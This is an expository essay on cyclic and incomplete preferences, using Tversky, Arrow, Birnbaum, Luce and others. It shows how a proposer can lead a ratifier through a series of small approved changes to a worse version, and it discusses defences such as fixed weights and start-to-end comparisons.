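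Requiring every change to improve the most important criterion works no better than the chair's veto did on the panel. If each change must make the system more accurate and also either kinder or clearer, the ratifier can't return to an earlier version, because every change raises accuracy. But the system can still end up both less kind and less clear than it was at the start.

A ratifier with no checklist can still acquire cyclic preferences from other people. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a benevolent dictator who wants to give the subjects the programme they would have chosen themselves, and who therefore has a reason to copy majority rule, including its cycles. They also describe a novice who buys a computer by following the majority of several consumer magazines. The majority's advice can be cyclic even if each magazine ranks the models consistently. A ratifier who approves changes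 on behalf of the public is in much the same position as the dictator, and one who follows the majority of three specialist reviewers is in the novice's position.

### Letting small differences go

Counting criteria gives them all equal importance. Tversky studied a rule for people who rank criteria by importance, the *lexicographic semiorder*. The person compares two options on the most important criterion and picks the better one if the gap is larger than some threshold. If the gap is smaller, the person treats the options as equal on that criterion and compares them on the next.

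There are good reasons to choose this way. In Tversky's example, an employer cares far more about applicants' intelligence than their experience, but knows that intelligence tests aren't perfectly reliable. The employer therefore disregards small gaps in test scores, because it would be silly to turn down an experienced applicant over a point or two.

Suppose three versions have the scores A = (6, 1), B = (4, 2) and C = (2, 3). The first number is the score on the more important criterion, and a gap on that criterion counts only if it is greater than 2.

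| Comparison | Gap on the first criterion | What decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | second criterion, 2 to 1 | B |
| B against C | 2 | second criterion, 3 to 2 | C |
| C against A | 4 | first criterion, 6 to 2 | A |

A proposer who offers B and then C moves the ratifier from A to a version they would have refused as a direct replacement for A. If the scale goes lower, the proposer can continue to (0, 4) and beyond. The ratifier keeps losing on the criterion they care about most, in exchange for small gains on one they care about less. They can see every loss, but each time they decide that it is too small to matter.

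The threshold causes the problem. If any gap on the first criterion were decisive, A would beat both B and C, and the ratifier would never give it up for either. But then the smallest advantage on the first criterion would outweigh any loss on the second, which is the unreasonable result the employer was trying to avoid.

Tversky thought that people also decide like this outside the laboratory. In his example, a car buyer intends to get the simplest model, at $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible. A good radio adds another $47 and power brakes another $64. Each extra seems worth buying, and the buyer ends up with every available accessory at a price of $2,593. The buyer may then realise that they would rather have the plain car than pay $504 for the extras.

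### Fixed weights

The remedy is to give each criterion a fixed weight and add up the results. Each version then has a single score, and preferences that follow these scores can't form a cycle. With equal weights, the four versions of the medical system score 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the ratifier turns down the first proposal.

In the example with A, B and C, let a point on the first criterion count as 1 and a point on the second count as w. The scores are then 6 + w, 4 + 2w and 2 + 3w. If w is less than 2, A is best and the ratifier keeps it. If w is more than 2, C is best, and a ratifier who goes from A to B to C would also have accepted C straight away. If w is exactly 2, all three versions score 8. Different proposers may benefit from different weights, but no fixed weight lets a proposer lead the ratifier to a version the ratifier would have refused at the start.

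Any method that gives each version its own score, without looking at what it is up against, has this advantage. Tversky proved how little room there is for methods that compare versions criterion by criterion instead. In his *additive difference model*, uᵢ(x) is the value of option x on criterion i, and a function φᵢ turns the gap between two options on that criterion into an advantage or a disadvantage. The person prefers x to y when

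φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0.

Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and a gap of a given size counts equally whichever option it favors. With three or more criteria, preferences and ties are both transitive if and only if every φᵢ is linear, so that a gap twice as large counts twice as much. The formula then reduces to comparing the options' weighted scores. With two criteria, the two functions need only match once the units are adjusted, and with one criterion transitivity always holds.

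Both risky rules apply a step function, an extreme case of non-linearity, to the gaps between versions. Counting criteria gives a gap of 1 the same importance as a gap of 3. The semiorder ignores a gap of 2 but lets a gap of 4 settle the comparison, although a gap of 4 is just two gaps of 2. The theorem allows a curved scale for the values themselves. A ratifier may think that the improvement from rude to civil matters more than the one from civil to warm, as long as this goes into each version's score before any versions are compared.

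The weights also have to stay the same from one comparison to the next. But in a 1974 experiment cited by Bar-Hillel and Margalit, Slovic and MacPhillamy found that people give more weight to a criterion when they have scores on it for both options. For example, three students might be competing for a scholarship. X has an A in English and a B in maths, Y has a B in English and an A in history, and Z has an A in maths and a B in history. A judge with this habit prefers X to Y because of English, Y to Z because of history, and Z to X because of maths. A proposer who chooses which test results to report for each version therefore partly decides the weights.

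### Criteria that share no scale

To weight the criteria, the ratifier must also be able to say how large a gain in kindness would make up for a given loss of accuracy. If the ratifier can only say which of two versions is kinder and which is more accurate, the criteria can't be weighted, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

Arrow proved his theorem for voters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes how later writers applied it to criteria. In that form, it covers methods of combining the criteria's rankings of three or more versions into an overall ranking. One of the conditions Arrow set for voting rules is that the overall ranking of any two versions depends only on how each criterion ranks those two against each other. If a method meets all of his conditions and always produces an overall ranking, the same criterion determines the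 result every time.

May used Arrow's theorem to argue that we should expect people to have circular preferences when their criteria conflict. *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker* (Steedman and Krause, 1986) applies the theorem to a single person, with Faust as the example of someone in conflict with himself. May's students illustrate the remaining options. The 21 who went by intelligence let one criterion dictate their ranking, the 17 with circular preferences had no ranking, and any who traded looks against money were using information about how large the differences were, which Arrow's conditions exclude.

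Measuring each criterion precisely isn't enough to escape the impossibility. Amartya Sen showed that even if each voter's gains and losses can be measured, the impossibility remains unless they can also be compared between voters. Similarly, knowing that one loss of accuracy is three times as large as another doesn't help the ratifier unless they can also weigh it against a gain in kindness.

A less demanding solution is for the ratifier to grade every version on every criterion with the same set of words, such as "excellent", "good", "acceptable" and "poor", and rank the versions by their middle grade. This meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. If the medical system's scores are grades on a common scale, v₀ and v₁ have a middle grade of 3, while v₂ and v₃ have a middle grade of 2, so a ratifier who approves only strict improvements never leaves v₀. The ratifier doesn't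 have to say how much better "good" is than "acceptable", but "good" has to mean the same for kindness as for accuracy. If the standards for awarding grades can differ freely between criteria, the grades contain no more information than the rankings did, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again.

Adding up rank positions, another apparent escape, gives the proposer a different kind of power. In an example from Bouyssou and colleagues, two criteria rank four options Q, P, R, S, and a third ranks them P, R, S, Q. The lowest total wins, so P wins with 5 to Q's 6. If R and S drop out, Q wins with 4 to P's 5, although neither P nor Q has changed. A proposer who wants Q can therefore get it by withdrawing R and S, which would have lost anyway.

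The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that Arrow's theorem doesn't fit a person weighing moral values. A voting method has to handle every combination of rankings because voters might want anything, whereas a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way. Her point about the theorem is fair, but it gives a ratifier little protection, because the proposer can look for new versions that the existing criteria rank in an awkward pattern. Some forms of the theorem also apply to a single fixed set of rankings. They assume that the method gives the same verdict whenever the criteria divide in the same way, as any checklist that just counts ticks does.

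### Noticing the circle

A stronger objection is that a single person applies all the criteria and can weigh them against each other. A committee that finds it has voted in a circle may have no agreed way to set one member's loss against another's gain. A single person can decide that the loss of clarity was too great and take back an approval. Tversky cites evidence that people who notice that their choices form a circle tend to revise them. Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree that people can make trade-offs between criteria and are more inclined to do so once they realise they are going in a circle. They think this is why researchers find it hard to produce such circles reliably.

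I would expect this to protect someone who lays all the versions out on a table.

It helps much less when someone sees one pair at a time. Tversky observed that most decisions are sequential, so people who choose y over x and then z over y may never compare z with x, which is often no longer available. Drift is even harder to notice, because the chain never returns to its starting point. A proposer who has led the ratifier from v₀ to v₃ has no reason to mention v₀ again. The ratifier needs a routine that brings v₀ back, such as a start-to-end comparison. Even the faulty rule would choose correctly here, since v₀ beats v₃ on all three criteria.

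A checklist can also rule out the remedy. People use checklists partly so that different reviewers reach the same verdict on the same facts, and a ratifier who sets the form aside because of an overall impression defeats that purpose. If the rules bind ratifiers to the form, they must approve the next step even if they notice the circle.

The way the proposer presents a change may matter too. Tversky argued that people are more likely to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one after another, and more likely to compare the differences between options when they see the criteria one after another. A summary that lists the changes under each criterion is convenient, but it encourages comparing differences, which can produce a cycle. Scoring each new version in full before looking at the old version's scores would encourage judging each version as a whole, which is less likely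 to produce one.

Some theorists don't think circular preferences need a remedy. Fishburn later wrote that reasonable people sometimes hold them and that the aversion to them is unjustified. Tversky also doubted that his rule was irrational, since it saves effort and usually comes close to what the person really prefers. But he added that people who use such shortcuts assume the world is not designed to take advantage of them. A ratifier can't assume this about a proposer who knows the checklist and chooses what to offer next.

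## Whether individual choices show real cycles or only inconsistency

Counting criteria and ignoring small differences can both produce a cycle. Psychologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether people's own preferences are also cyclic when nobody gives them a checklist. They agree that people sometimes choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, but disagree about whether these choices reflect what the person wants or result from a slip or a change of mind between questions.

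A single round of questions can't show whether a person's preferences are really cyclic or the person only answered inconsistently. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the wrong option one time in ten. A mistake only on A against C produces a cycle, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. Mistakes on both of the other questions, with A against C answered correctly, produce a cycle in the opposite direction, with a probability of 0.9%. So among 100 people with orderly preferences, about nine would appear to have cyclic ones.

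Repeating the questions helps because people rarely make the same slips twice. The person in the example would show the more common cycle twice in a row less than 1% of the time. Someone whose preferences really formed that cycle, and who slipped equally often, would show it twice 53% of the time. But repetition can also mislead, because people may remember their earlier answers or change their preferences before they are asked again.

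### Tversky's gamblers

Tversky's main experiment used five gambles, each with a single prize. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, repeated the experiment with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $26.60 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $25.20 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $22.40 |

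The participants saw the chances as slices of a wheel, where a difference of one part in 24 is easy to overlook. If they ignored these small differences, as Tversky expected, they would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e for the larger prize, but e to a for the better odds.

Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to have circular preferences. Each chose 20 times between the gambles in each of ten pairs, with decoy questions in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and by that measure some of the eight had circular preferences.

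Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky's statistical test was faulty. With the right test, only one of the violations of transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over twenty years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

### A different ranking every day

Counting majorities can mislead even with the right statistics. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. Over the months, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. He begins to doubt her rationality, but she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is transitive every day but changes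 from day to day, so her combined choices form a cycle, as those of Condorcet's three voters do.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a *mixture model*, in which a person has a complete, transitive ranking at every moment but may have a different one the next time. The chance that they choose x over y is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. Whenever a ranking puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z, so the three probabilities must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

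P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so her choices fit the model. Another student's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices form a transitive ranking, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which no mixture of transitive rankings can produce.

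Very little of the published evidence for circular preferences survived this test. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 data sets, including May's, that each pooled many people's answers. Twelve violated the inequality, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. Six of Tversky's eight participants also violated it, but only one did so significantly, even though Tversky had picked them for their tendency to choose in circles.

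In their own experiment, 18 unscreened students chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair. The pairs came from Tversky's gambles, a set with equal expected winnings, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. That gave 54 tests, of which two or three should fail by chance at the usual 5% level. Two failed, both from the same student. Counting circular triples would have given a very different impression, because the failed tests contained 29 and 46, while twelve of the tests that didn't fail contained more than 29.

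Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming". But he thought that the new test had much the same weakness as the old one, because it still looked at each pair of options separately. He gave an example of two people who each go through the same three questions 100 times:

| Pattern within one round | Person 1 | Person 2 |
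|---|---|---|
| A over B over C (transitive) | 33 | 0 |
| C over A over B (transitive) | 33 | 0 |
| B over C over A (transitive) | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| *Share choosing A over B* | 66% | 66% |
| *Share choosing B over C* | 67% | 66% |
| *Share choosing C over A* | 67% | 66% |

Both people pass the test with almost the same shares, although the first never chooses in a circle and the second always does. We can't tell which of the two Tversky's participants resembled, because only the shares survive.

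Someone with a single fixed ranking can also fail the test through ordinary mistakes. If they misjudge two of the questions 10% of the time and the third 30% of the time, their choices split 90%, 90% and 70%, the same as the second adviser's.

In Birnbaum's *true-and-error model*, a person's real preferences stay fixed during a short session and may or may not be transitive. Each answer has some chance, e, of being a mistake. The experimenter asks every question twice in a session and treats any disagreement between the two answers as error. The answers disagree when exactly one is a mistake, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e), so if someone contradicts themselves 18% of the time, e is 10%. From e, the experimenter can work out how often each complete pattern of answers, including circular ones, reflects what the person really preferred at the time.

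### Gambles built to produce cycles

Perhaps Tversky's gambles were simply bad at bringing out circular preferences. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, drew attention to sets of gambles that contain a voting cycle of their own. Suppose three gambles each pay one of three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10, 10 or 10.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

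If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y two times out of three, and Y pays more than Z two times out of three. But Z pays more than X five times out of nine, because it wins whenever it pays 27, and when it pays 5 while X pays 3. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay the larger prize will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X without making a mistake.

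Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tried 11 such sets on 100 people, who answered every question twice. They concluded that a cycle can be the most common pattern of preference, even after allowing for transitive preferences combined with random variation. Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one the gambles were designed to produce. Birnbaum reanalysed the answers with his own model and also found real cycles, though fewer. He estimated that 11% of the preference patterns were cycles in the expected direction and about 18% were cycles in the other. The evidence for cycles was significant in four of the 11 sets.

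A group result like this could mean that everyone has circular preferences occasionally or that a few people have them all the time. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), Birnbaum gave those four sets to 22 people and asked every question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Most people's answers were consistent with transitive preferences. Seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time, and 14 changed their preferences during the study. Among 220 students who answered questions about the same four sets in two short blocks, circular patterns made up only about 3% of estimated preferences, though this was still more than a transitive model could explain.

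### Fast answers

Everyone in this dispute has had to assume something about how people make mistakes, so opponents could always reply with a different assumption. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) tried to settle the dispute by measuring how long people took to choose. People choose more slowly and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If cycles were only mistakes, most of them should contain at least one slow choice.

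Their test asks whether, for every time limit t, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as they chose y. Out of all the times the person faced the choice between x and y, let S(x, t) be the share in which they chose x and took no longer than t, and let S(y, t) be the corresponding share for y. The test then requires

S(x, t) ≥ S(y, t), whatever the limit t.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if this holds, the person prefers x or is indifferent, and if the inequality is strict for some t, they strictly prefer x. The proof doesn't depend on the form of the errors, as long as they average to zero and a stronger preference always means a faster answer. A cycle counts as real only if every preference in it passes the test.

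One participant, for example, chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of cases, the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 gamble in 60%. All three preferences passed the test. A second participant's choices also formed a cycle, with shares of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the last preference failed the test, so the cycle might have been an accident.

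Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two earlier experiments, by Davis-Stober and colleagues (2015) and Kalenscher and colleagues (2010). Participants in the 2010 experiment made their choices in a brain scanner.

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 |
| Relevant choices per person | 960 | 200 |
| Possible cycles in which every preference passed the test | 21% | 54% |
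| Share of those that were circular | 19% | 14% |

The circular share varied widely between people, from 2% to 40% in the first experiment and from zero to 50% in the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that some people's preferences really are nontransitive.

The most important finding for a ratifier is that people in these circles usually accepted a series of small trades, such as a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, but turned down the same overall change when they saw it as one large trade. The participant in the example would go from the $450 gamble to the $425 one, and from the $425 gamble to the $400 one, and so would drift in two steps to a gamble they liked less than the first. This circle runs in the opposite direction from the one Tversky expected, so his explanation, that people overlook small differences in the odds, can't account for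 it.

"Conclusive" may still be too strong, because the theorem applies to exact frequencies and response times, which an experiment can only estimate. The 60% in the first participant's circle means 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin flipped 20 times lands heads at least 12 times in about a quarter of cases. Some of the circles that passed the test may be due to chance. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first circulated the work in 2022, and the 2024 version is still a working paper.

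### Where the dispute stands

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Birnbaum finds that most people are transitive most of the time, and even in the results of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, more than four fifths of the cycles that can be judged turn out to reflect transitive preferences. The dispute is over the minority that appear circular. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) compared several models to see which best explained people's choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that such a comparison cannot rule out a transitive model that has not yet been included, whereas their own test is meant to rule out all transitive models at once.

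*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also warns against reading too much into group averages. It re-examines an experiment in which 31 people chose between snacks and also said ten times whether they wanted each of two items. Nine always wanted only the first, six always wanted only the second, seven always wanted both, and four never wanted either. The other five gave inconsistent answers. Although most participants were consistent, their averaged answers would look like those of one very indecisive person.

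The dispute matters less for someone who approves changes one at a time, because inconsistent choices can also lead them in a circle. If error explains all the cycles, it must be common. In 1993, Sopher and Gigliotti explained a set of apparent cycles without circular preferences, but only by assuming that people answer some questions wrongly more than 25% of the time. If the cycles come from changes of mind, a proposer can wait for the right moment to offer each change. The adviser who always walks to the nearest place would move from the alumni centre to the coffee shop on a Friday, from the coffee shop to the library on a Wednesday, and from the library back to the alumni centre on a Monday, preferring the new place each time.

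A proposer needs approvals, and doesn't care whether they reflect the ratifier's real preferences.

### When the order of the questions changes the odds

The simplest mathematical description of an inconsistent chooser comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Each option has a scale value u, and the probability of choosing it is its value divided by the total for all available options. If u(a) = 3, u(b) = 2 and u(c) = 1, someone offered all three chooses a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/6. Someone offered only a and b chooses a with probability 3/5.

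Underneath the randomness, this person has a transitive ranking, and in every pair they choose the better option more often than not. Even so, the order of the questions matters. Hauser (1986), in *Agendas and Consumer Choice*, analysed knockout tournaments, in which the winner of one comparison goes on to the next. Suppose b meets c first, and the winner meets a. Then a wins with probability

(2/3 × 3/5) + (1/3 × 3/4) = 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

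If a enters first, it has to beat both of the others, and its chance is only 3/5 × 3/4 = 0.45. The same sums for all three options give:

| Option | Chosen from all three at once | Enters last | Enters in the first pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (value 3) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| b (value 2) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| c (value 1) | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Entering last helps every option and helps the worst one most. A proposer who wants c can more than triple its chances by introducing it last.

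A ratifier who approves changes one at a time is running a tournament of this kind, with the version in force always in the first pair. That version is replaced the first time it loses a comparison. If a is in force and the proposer makes ten separate offers, each with a scale value of 1, a wins each comparison three times out of four but survives all ten less than 6% of the time.

Hauser also studied top-down agendas, in which people first choose a group of options and then choose within it, like a tourist who decides on Italian food before picking a restaurant. He proved that Luce's rule is the only rule for random choice that no top-down agenda can affect. Under Luce's rule, the chance of choosing a group is the group's share of the total value, and the chance of then choosing an option is its share of the group's value, so multiplying the two always gives the option's original share.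 For example, with a and b as one group, a wins with probability 5/6 × 3/5, which is a half, as before. Knockout tournaments can affect choices even under Luce's rule, and Hauser knew of no rule that they leave unaffected.

Luce's rule can't be right in general, because it ignores similarity between options. If people are equally likely to choose a Honda or a Buick, adding a second, almost identical Honda should mostly split the Honda buyers between the two Hondas. Luce's rule would raise Honda's total share from 50% to 67%. Tversky's alternative, *elimination by aspects*, avoids this problem. The chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option is left.

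Top-down agendas can greatly change what people who choose this way pick. Suppose a shop sells four televisions, in colour or black and white, and each either a large console or a portable. The features have the weights from one of Hauser's examples: 0.251 for colour, 0.249 for black and white, 0.499 for console and 0.001 for portable. If the shop shows all four together, a customer picks the black-and-white portable about once in a thousand times. Now suppose the customer must first choose between two pairs, one of which contains the black-and-white portable and the colour console. The customer picks that pair about half the time. The black-and-white portable's features have a quarter of the pair's total weight, so its overall chance rises to 12.5%.

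Pairing the worst option with the best always helps the worst one when the two share no features. The effect depends on which features the paired options share. Hauser proved that it makes no difference if the shop first asks customers to choose between colour and black and white, or between console and portable.

He also worked out how to seed a tournament among four options like these when one feature makes a large difference and the other a small one. Starting with options that differ in the important feature helps those already likely to win, while starting with the close comparisons helps the weaker options. So a proposer who favours a weak version should put the close comparisons first.

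### Asking again until the answer is yes

Hauser's tournaments end after a fixed number of rounds, but a proposer who is refused can often ask again. The following calculation is an illustration, not an experimental result.

Write each scale value as u = eᵛ, where v measures how good the option is. Luce's rule then says that a ratifier approves a change for the worse, a step down of size s, with probability

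1 / (1 + eˢ).

*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes this rule, known as the binary logit or Bradley–Terry–Luce model, as the most widely used model of choice with response error. Under it, the ratifier approves a step down of 1 about 27% of the time and a step down of 5 0.7% of the time. Assume also that the answers are independent, that the proposer can resubmit a rejected change any number of times, and that nobody ever proposes going back up.

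An approval takes an average of 1 + eˢ proposals, which is one divided by the chance of approval. A fall of 5 in one step therefore takes about 149 proposals. If the proposer divides the fall into five steps of 1, each step takes 1 + e proposals, or about 3.7, and the whole fall takes about 19.

| Steps | Size of each step | Chance of approval per proposal | Average number of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
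| 1 | 5 | 0.7% | 149 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.6% | 26 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 22% | 18 |
| 5 | 1 | 27% | 19 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 38% | 26 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 48% | 105 |

Very small steps are inefficient because the proposer needs so many of them, even though the ratifier approves almost half. The best step size is about 1.3, however far the proposer wants to go. At that size, each unit of decline takes about 3.6 proposals, so the number of proposals grows in proportion to the total fall. With a single large step, it grows exponentially. A fall of 10 takes about 22,000 proposals in one step, but only 36 in eight steps.

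This ratifier has a fixed, complete and transitive ranking, and rejects a step down of 1 nearly three-quarters of the time. But a rejection leaves the current version in place, while an approval makes the lower version the new starting point. Splitting a change into smaller steps cuts the work by almost 90% here, though it would be pointless with a perfectly consistent ratifier.

Comparing the final version with the original is a strong defence, because it replaces five questions that are fairly easy to get wrong with one that is hard to get wrong. The ratifier chooses the original 99.3% of the time. Suppose the change must pass this comparison, and the original is restored if it fails. Each attempt then takes about 19 proposals plus the comparison, and only one attempt in 149 succeeds, so the proposer needs more than 2,900 questions on average. Proposing the final version directly would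 take 149. But the defence depends on restoring the original after each failure. If the last version stays in force and the proposer may request another comparison, the comparison adds only 149 questions on average.

### Limits on asking again

The proposer's advantage depends on persistence. Suppose they get a fixed number of tries at each step, and the process stops for good if all of them fail. The chance of completing the fall of 5 is then:

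| Tries allowed per step | One step of 5 | Five steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 31% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 80% |

With only one try, dividing up the change makes success less likely, because the proposer has to be lucky five times in a row. Allowing a second try reverses this. A strict rule against resubmission would therefore protect an inconsistent ratifier well, but it is hard to enforce because the proposer can reword the change or propose a slightly different one. The rule would have to cover every proposal that leads in the same direction.

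Requiring two approvals for every change helps less. Each step of 1 then takes nearly 14 rounds of two questions on average, and the whole fall takes 69 rounds. A single step of 5 would take about 22,000 rounds. The second approval is far better at stopping large changes than small ones, so it gives the proposer an even stronger reason to take small steps.

All these figures assume that the ratifier's answers are independent, but real answers aren't. If a ratifier always gives the same answer to a particular change, mistaken or not, asking again is useless. The proposer's chances are then those in the first row of the table, unless the proposer can find another change of the same size that the ratifier judges afresh. The same is true if the ratifier records past decisions and refuses to reopen them without new information.

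Birnbaum found something between these extremes. His participants' answers weren't independent, and for 21 of the 22, preferences tended to reverse more often between sessions that were further apart. If ratifiers behave the same way, repeating a question after a minute will mostly get the same answer, apart from slips, while repeating it after a month is closer to an independent draw. A daily limit on proposals would then do little to stop a proposer who is willing to wait.

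Answers to different questions can also vary together. Suppose the ratifier is exhausted one day in ten, approves everything on that day and judges perfectly on the others. A proposer who asks every day will wait ten days on average, and can then get the whole fall approved in one step. Dividing the fall into smaller steps brings no advantage. The ratifier can defend against this by making each decision on more than one day.

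The logit rule can overstate the proposer's chance of getting a worsening change accepted, because it depends only on how much worse the change is overall. Birnbaum gives the example of someone who is equally likely to choose a trip to Paris or a trip to Rome. They will always choose Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, although the logit rule predicts almost an even split. If the choice is between Paris and Rome plus a dollar, they are still equally likely to choose either. By the same reasoning, a ratifier will nearly always reject a change that makes things slightly worse with no gain in return, so the proposer has to include some gain in every step to make the comparison difficult.

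## Options the ratifier cannot rank

Birnbaum's traveller may have no ranking of Paris and Rome at all, and pick one only because they have to go somewhere.

Two options are *unranked* when a person prefers neither and doesn't value them equally. Preferences that leave some options unranked are incomplete. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, gives the example of a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Each is better in some respects, and that may be all we can say about how they compare.

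Chang's best-known example shows why this isn't indifference. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to be the more creative artist. A slightly more creative Mozart still wouldn't seem more creative than Michelangelo. But if the real Mozart and Michelangelo were equally creative, any improvement to Mozart would make him the more creative of the two. So neither is more creative, and they aren't equal. This is called the *small-improvement argument*.

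Nobody can tell from a single choice whether a person is indifferent between two options or unable to rank them, because in both cases the person might take either one. The difference appears in a series of choices. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, showed that swaps between equally good options never leave a person worse off, but swaps between unranked options can.

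Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, treats a preference as a disposition to rank options a certain way if one compares them. A ratifier who hasn't yet thought about a change therefore needs more time. Their preferences have a gap only if they have thought about the change and still can't rank it.

Philosophers disagree about what a gap is, and the answer makes some difference to a ratifier. Joseph Raz held that unranked options are incomparable and that reason can't guide the choice between them. If so, the ratifier has nothing left to find out. Chang thinks the options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. On her view, a choice between them can still be justified. John Broome attributes the gap to vagueness because he thinks "better" has no sharp boundary here, just as "bald" has none. A ratifier who agrees with Broome can draw the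 boundary anywhere within the vague region, but must then keep it there.

### Approving whatever isn't worse

Suppose the ratifier scores each version of the medical system for accuracy and kindness and has no way to weigh one against the other. One version is better than another if it scores higher on both. Otherwise the ratifier cannot rank them. The version in force scores (5, 5), with accuracy first.

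The ratifier still needs a rule for changes they can't rank. Many approval procedures amount to asking whether anyone objects, and a ratifier who can't call a change worse may feel they have no objection. Suppose they approve every change they don't rank as worse. Versions that do harm score below zero.

| Version | Change in accuracy | Change in kindness | Against (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | +1 | −4 | unranked |
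| (0, 2) | −6 | +1 | worse |
| (1, −2) | +1 | −4 | worse |
| (−5, −1) | −6 | +1 | worse |

Two approvals take the system from (5, 5) to (0, 2), which is lower on both standards. The next two lower it by the same amounts, and the proposer can continue for as long as the scale allows. From (0, 2), the ratifier would gladly go back to (5, 5), which completes a cycle. This cycle needs only two criteria, whereas counting criteria needs at least three to produce one.

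The proposer needs at most two approvals to reach any destination. To get from (5, 5) to (−100, −100), it first offers (5.1, −100.1), which is slightly more accurate, and then (−100, −100), which is slightly kinder than the first offer. Under this rule, a single ratifier is easier to lead astray than McKelvey's committee, where the proposer needs more votes the farther out it wants to go.

Limiting the size of each change only slows the decline in both scores. If neither score may move by more than 1 at a time, the proposer can go from (5, 5) to (5.1, 4) and then to (4.1, 4.1), lowering both scores by 0.9 for every two approvals. Having the ratifier toss a coin over unranked changes doesn't help much either, because if the proposer can resubmit rejected changes, each step takes two proposals on average instead of one.

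On Broome's reading, the ratifier's mistake was to weigh the criteria differently in the two comparisons. Suppose accuracy has a weight of w and kindness a weight of 1 − w, and we add up the weighted scores. Then (6, 1) beats (5, 5) only if w is more than 0.8, and (0, 2) beats (6, 1) only if w is less than about 0.14. No single weight justifies both approvals, so the ratifier in effect gave accuracy nearly all the weight in the first comparison and very little in the second. As with three criteria, any fixed weight would have stopped the chain, even one chosen at random.

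Narrowing the doubt about w without removing it rules out some changes, but the ratifier can still end up worse off on both scores. Suppose the ratifier is sure that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and rejects a change only if it is worse at every weight in that range. They now reject (6, 1), which totals at most 4, against 5 for (5, 5). But they approve (6, 3.6), which totals 5.04 at a weight of 0.6, and then (4.6, 4.6), which beats it by 4.6 to 4.56 at a weight of 0.4. Both scores have fallen by 0.4 in two approvals, and the proposer can repeat the process.

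### Approving only what is better

The ratifier could instead approve a change only if it is better. In the example, the ratifier would then refuse (6, 1), and the series of worsening changes would not start. Every approved change raises both scores, so no series of approvals can return to its starting point or end at a worse option, however many pairs of options the ratifier cannot rank.

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986, makes this rule part of a theory of choice. Bewley drops the assumption that preferences are complete and adds an *inertia assumption*, under which a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. In this theory, people can't rank some options because they don't know the probabilities involved. The economist Frank Knight had called this uncertainty, to distinguish it from risk, where people know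 the probabilities.

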